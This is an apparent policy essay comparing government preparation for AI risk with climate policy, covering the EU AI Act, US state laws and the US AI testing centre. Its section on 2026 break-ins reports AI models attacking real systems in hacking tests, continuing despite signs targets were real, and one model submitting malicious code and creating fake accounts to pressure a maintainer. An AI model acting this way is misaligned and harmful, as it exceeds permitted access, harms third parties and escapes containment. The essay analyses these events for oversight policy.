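Mathematicians began warning about machines that people could not control only a few years after Keeling started measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa. Governments set up almost nothing to deal with that danger until 2023, but have since moved faster than they did on climate change. The European Union and California have binding rules for developers of the most capable AI models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

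| Date | Step | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–65 | Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good publish early warnings | Knowledge |
| 2000 | The Singularity Institute opens | Institution |
| 2005 | Oxford opens the Future of Humanity Institute | Institution |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Knowledge |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes experiments | Knowledge |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | Institution |
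| 2024 | The EU opens its AI Office and the AI Act becomes law | Institution and binding policy |
| August 2025 | EU duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | Binding policy |
| January 2026 | California's frontier AI law takes effect | Binding policy |
| From July 2026 | Companies disclose that their models broke into outside systems | Results |
| August 2026 | The European Commission gains power to enforce the duties | Binding policy |
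| January 2027 | New York and Illinois laws take effect | Binding policy |

The table lists only accidents as results, because AI has no equivalent of the carbon dioxide record to show whether the danger is rising or falling.

### From two warnings to a field

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who give a machine a goal should be sure it is the one they really want, since they may not be able to interfere later. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer ones. Keeling's measurements showed within a few years that carbon dioxide was rising, but a government that took Good's argument seriously in 1965 would have had nothing to measure.

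The first organisations were small and private. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded to build advanced AI but turned to its dangers within a few years. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord and Cotton-Barratt worked, trained many people who later entered AI policy. It closed in 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money.

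*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two American universities, gave engineers practical problems to work on, such as how to stop a system from finding loopholes in its reward. Governments paid little attention until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year, Britain and the United States had both announced AI safety institutes.

Governments took 58 years to respond to AI risk, counting from Good's 1965 paper. A fairer starting point is 2014, when a detailed case for the risk reached a wide audience. The first government institutes followed nine years later, the same gap as between the Charney report and the IPCC. Binding duties took 11 years for AI and 26 for climate change, counting to the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force. But AI also changed faster. It went from labelling photographs to writing software in those 11 years, while atmospheric carbon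 dioxide rose by only about 13% in the 26.

### The laws that bind developers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, and legislators added rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. The Act now requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. Reaching that point would have taken longer if legislators had not already had a bill to amend.

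In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours and impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

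Congress could override much of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would set national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a draft that would also have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. That provision drew the most opposition, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

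### America's testing centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute tested new models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security and foreign AI.

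The centre's staff kept testing under its new name, so it survived a change of president better than the White House pandemic office did. But Congress gave it only $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026.

| Proposal or allocation | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress, 2024–2026 | $10 million |
| The same, with a loan from a government technology fund | About $15 million in 2026 |
| Bill to establish the centre in law | $20 million |
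| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Independent estimate of what its assigned tasks need | $84 million |
| Estimate by the bill's sponsor | About $100 million |

The $84 million estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which budgeted about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for the computing power they need to run tests. IFP also estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million. This version could run basic tests but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

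Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, considers its $20 million insufficient. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives another reason, that a House rule prevented the bill from authorising more than $20 million. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to vote the money each year.

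The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, but it had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Republicans hoped to pass a broader AI bill before Democrats take control of the House on 3 January. According to the article, that bill would include $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029.

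The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official told reporters everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November, and the head of NIST was still running the centre as well.

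In June the White House reportedly ordered the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. A week earlier, President Trump had told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of how well AI models carry out cyber attacks. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to ask the White House to let the centre publish where possible (Budd, 2026). He pointed out that the centre's published research had helped businesses avoid Chinese models with security flaws.

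Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But the centre could publish a model's overall result and withhold the method. As of early November it was not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still works on testing methods, and on 24 November it issued a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's performance, which is open for public comment until 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

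In September Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated at the end of that month, lists seventeen assigned tasks and six teams, and none of the teams was hiring.

The centre's lack of influence is a more serious problem than its name. Transformer reports that it played only a minor part in the administration's decisions to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but neither officials nor companies have to act on its findings.

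The White House wants the centre's leaders closer to its decisions. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior officials would move there and report to its science and cyber directors. This could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money, though critics fear that officials could suppress awkward findings. Britain's institute also has close links to ministers, and its technology chief, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister. Such links are less worrying if an institute can still publish, but CAISSI has lost that protection.

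A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but the Office of Technology Assessment kept its legal basis and still closed. Congress could also require CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time, and set a deadline for appointing a director.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Including the personnel chief could help, since hiring is one of the government's main weaknesses.

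The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. The report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. STL.News (2026) adds that the force is expected to review how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The force itself has no regulatory powers.

A 120-day review can identify who is responsible for what, but it can't build much. The force also depends on Jay Clayton, who has other jobs. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that he would temporarily run that office too, while still leading the intelligence agencies. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department has set up its own AI task force as a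 contact point. Its work is mainly law enforcement, so it does not add to the government's ability to test or contain a model.

### Britain, Europe and America compared

Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, and appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it that June. In November the taskforce demonstrated tests of AI models at an international summit at Bletchley Park, where it became the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

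The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, mainly to carry out the AI Act.

| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of creation | Announced November 2023, first director February 2024 | About seven months from announcement to first public tests | Months to open, but more than five years from the bill to enforcement |
| Staff | Less than a third of Britain's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125, many of whom do not test models |
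| Budget | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan | About $80–90 million a year | About €46.5 million at launch |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, test models, impose fines and order a model's withdrawal |

The British figure is consistent with two estimates of the gap between the budgets. The Associated Press puts Britain's budget at about eight times America's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times, but Transformer includes the loan. IFP calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget as Britain, its centre would get $850 million a year. That would be far more than the centre could usefully spend at first, because there are few experienced testers.

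None of the three has both strong expertise and strong powers. Britain's institute regularly finds weaknesses in American models. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their documentation for recent models, credited it with finding several, but did not credit the American centre with any. But the institute relies on companies to give it access. The EU can demand access, although many of its staff work on policy, research funding or support for industry.

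Britain could pass a law giving its testers access to models while they are respected, and the EU could hire more testers now that it can use them. The American centre needs both legal access and more testers. A bill by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for 30 days before release, which could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a company could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If there were too few testers, a model could therefore be released without anyone having examined it, even though review was mandatory.

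### Does Britain's quick start disprove the case for early preparation?

Britain built a working team for testing AI in months, which seems to contradict the 2015 claim that such capacity takes decades to build. When Hogarth arrived, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. By September 2023, the taskforce's researchers had about 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI.

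Those 50 years of experience came from work done before the taskforce existed. Leung had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, part of the field Dafoe was trying to establish around 2016. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's research director, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind since about 2017. The taskforce also used outside groups, such as the one that became METR, which already knew how to test models for dangerous behaviour. Google DeepMind had been based in London since 2010, so Britain had an unusual supply of researchers.

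Universities, donors and companies had therefore done the slow work of training people, mostly over five to ten years. That fits Ord's experience better than the claim that preparation takes decades. Governments can build a testing team quickly if they can hire people others have trained.

Governments cannot all hire specialists in AI safety and governance at once. On the rough counts given earlier, about 400 people worked full-time in the field in 2022. If ten governments had each tried to hire 30 of them the following year, they would have needed three-quarters of the field. Britain benefited from moving early, and a country starting now has to compete for staff with Britain, other governments and the AI companies.

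The quick start also built only the capacity to test models. To assemble its testers, Britain needed money, a respected leader and freedom to hire unusually fast. More than three years later, the institute still has no legal power over developers, and requiring them to give it access to a model would take an act of Parliament.

### What the break-ins of 2026 showed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. They continued despite signs that the systems were real. Meta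 and Google also confirmed break-ins by their own models.

The UK AI Security Institute also had an accident in July. During a test with internet access switched on, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that no harm had resulted, and that telling the model the target was a real person did not make it attack less often.

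In these cases, even leading developers and the best-funded public testing body did not reliably contain their models. The configuration errors were ordinary ones that a checklist or an independent inspection could catch. The models' behaviour was harder to fix, because they did not reliably stop even when they had identified a target as real. The incidents happened in tests that encouraged hacking, and they do not prove that an AI system could escape permanently or take over. Still, containment should not depend on the model behaving well after someone makes a mistake, just as a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses needs safeguards that work even if someone leaves a door open.

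The public also learned of these incidents mainly because the organisations involved disclosed them. A government that depends on voluntary disclosure cannot tell whether a drop in reported incidents means that models are safer or that companies are disclosing less. No standard test exists for how safely AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, behave in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, points out that checking only the final answer can miss a serious mistake in an earlier step.

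IFP reports that the US government was largely unprepared when the AI model Mythos was released in the spring, despite more than a year's notice that AI would soon be able to carry out large cyber attacks on its own. Officials hurriedly formed a task force and called in the heads of the banks. Weeks after the release, CISA, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* that the agency had also lost many staff and gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director.

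After the break-ins, several things happened within about four months:

- In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports.
- In September leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal safeguards. Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration has not said how it will check compliance.
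- In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force.
- In November House Republicans proposed a board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* notes that it would have no power to enforce rules.
- Also in November, members of both parties formed a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents and brief Congress on them.

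After Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties in five months, starting from guidelines they already had. Congress also had a draft before the OpenAI disclosure. Obernolte and Trahan had published it in June, but it combined widely supported rules on reporting and audits with disputed limits on state laws. According to Transformer, the dispute over those limits left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Anyone preparing a law for a crisis should put the parts that most legislators accept in a separate bill.

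The proposed AI investigation board is one of the more useful ideas, even without enforcement powers. American air accident investigators cannot regulate airlines either, but their findings often change how airlines operate. An AI board would need access to companies' records and the right to publish its findings.

### How the two risks differ

| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Carbon dioxide would take about a century to double at its recent rate | The length of software task AI can complete doubles within months |
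| Measurability | One global measure of the cause, and long temperature records | Many tests, which date quickly and may miss dangerous abilities |
| Scientific agreement | Near-universal on the cause, and close on the scale | Wide disagreement on likelihood, timing and mechanism |
| Number of actors | Billions of users, though five large emitters produce about two-thirds of fossil emissions | A few leading developers and chip makers, but many users and free models |
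| Who holds the expertise | Mostly universities and public agencies | Mostly the companies that build the models |
| Reversibility | Much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries | Hosted models can be shut down, but copied models cannot be recalled |
| Can the technology help? | Clean energy replaces the source of harm | AI can help find and fix dangers, but may share the faults |

AI changes so fast that tests of it go out of date, and because the tests are weak, experts have little common evidence to settle their disagreements. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put it at 10% or more. Climate scientists also disagree about extreme outcomes,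 but they agree on the mechanism of warming and on a central estimate that has held since 1979.

AI has few major developers, which makes it look more like the ozone problem than like fossil fuels. A regulator can inspect a handful of companies, as governments did with makers of CFCs, and very few factories make the most advanced chips. This advantage lasts only while the dangerous models stay with a few developers. Once somebody publishes a capable model for anyone to download, the regulator has to oversee thousands of users.

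A climate planner would be most surprised by how much governments depend on AI companies for expertise. Exxon's scientists forecast warming accurately, but public researchers could make equally good forecasts from open data. Officials cannot reproduce an unreleased AI model from public information. Outside evaluators help, but AI companies can limit their access or stop using them. Governments therefore need a legal right to information and scientists who can understand it.

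AI can help to some extent with the risks it creates. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker exploit them or help the owner fix them first, and the outcome depends partly on who gets access to the model sooner. CISA's weeks without Mythos were therefore a missed opportunity as well as a gap in defence. Using AI to check whether another AI is trustworthy is harder, because both may have the same fault, or the checker may produce the answers its trainers would favour.

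### Climate lessons that carry over

The IPCC's main achievement was to give rival governments a common set of facts before they agreed on what to do. The *International AI Safety Report* is a partial equivalent, and it can appear more often because governments do not approve it line by line. It needs results from government testers, so the American halt on publication weakens the report as well as the agency involved. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, plans a bill to let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese ones on common safety measures and tests. Such cooperation would be easier to arrange than a treaty, and would make a later treaty easier to verify.

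For AI, as for climate change, it matters that more than one institution can do the same work. Scripps kept its own carbon dioxide record alongside the government's, and Britain's AI institute can still test American models while the American centre is short of money and leaders. But companies could withdraw the institute's access to their models, whereas a laboratory needs no one's permission to sample the air.

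British judges could enforce carbon budgets because the budgets contained numbers, but they gave ministers wide discretion over plans for adapting to climate change. AI laws that require a developer to publish a safety plan resemble the adaptation plans, which were harder to enforce. A court can easily decide whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours, but would find it harder to judge whether its safety plan is adequate. Legislators could make more duties checkable, for example by requiring developers to cut a model's internet connection within a stated time and to prove in a drill that they can.

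The Illinois audit requirement may create steady demand for people who can examine AI models, just as German subsidies created a market for solar panels. But auditors need years of experience, and doubling their number will not reliably make each one 20% cheaper to hire. Legislators who require audits should also pay for training, or the new demand may mostly raise the wages of existing experts.

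### Climate lessons that mislead

Some of the best climate institutions would be too slow for AI. The UK Parliament sets carbon budgets twelve years ahead, but a limit on AI models set in 2026 for 2038 would almost certainly refer to the wrong systems. The EU had a smaller version of this problem when it had to add general-purpose models to a bill that was only two years old. AI laws can set lasting duties, such as reporting and access for inspectors, and let a technical body update the tests every few months.

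Waiting for scientists to agree is a worse strategy for AI than it was for climate change. Climate scientists had a sound central estimate of the warming from carbon dioxide by 1979, but AI researchers may go on disagreeing until the systems they disagree about exist. An IPCC-style report that every government accepts could therefore come well after the decision it was meant to inform.

Climate policy also encourages people to think that partial success always helps, because each tenth of a degree of warming avoided reduces harm. Partial success also helps against AI-assisted fraud and most cyber attacks. It may not help against loss of control, where containing nine out of ten dangerous systems could still leave one that nobody can stop. For that risk, governments need safeguards that do not all fail together, and a way to stop development while they repair them.

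Governments would need to require AI companies to use safety tools even if those tools became cheap, because the market alone would not solve the problem. Solar panels produce the same electricity as a coal plant without the carbon dioxide, but buyers of advanced AI want it to plan, write software and act on its own, and those same abilities make it dangerous. Safer models may sell better where customers value reliability, but a company can still gain by releasing a more capable model before anyone knows how to control it.
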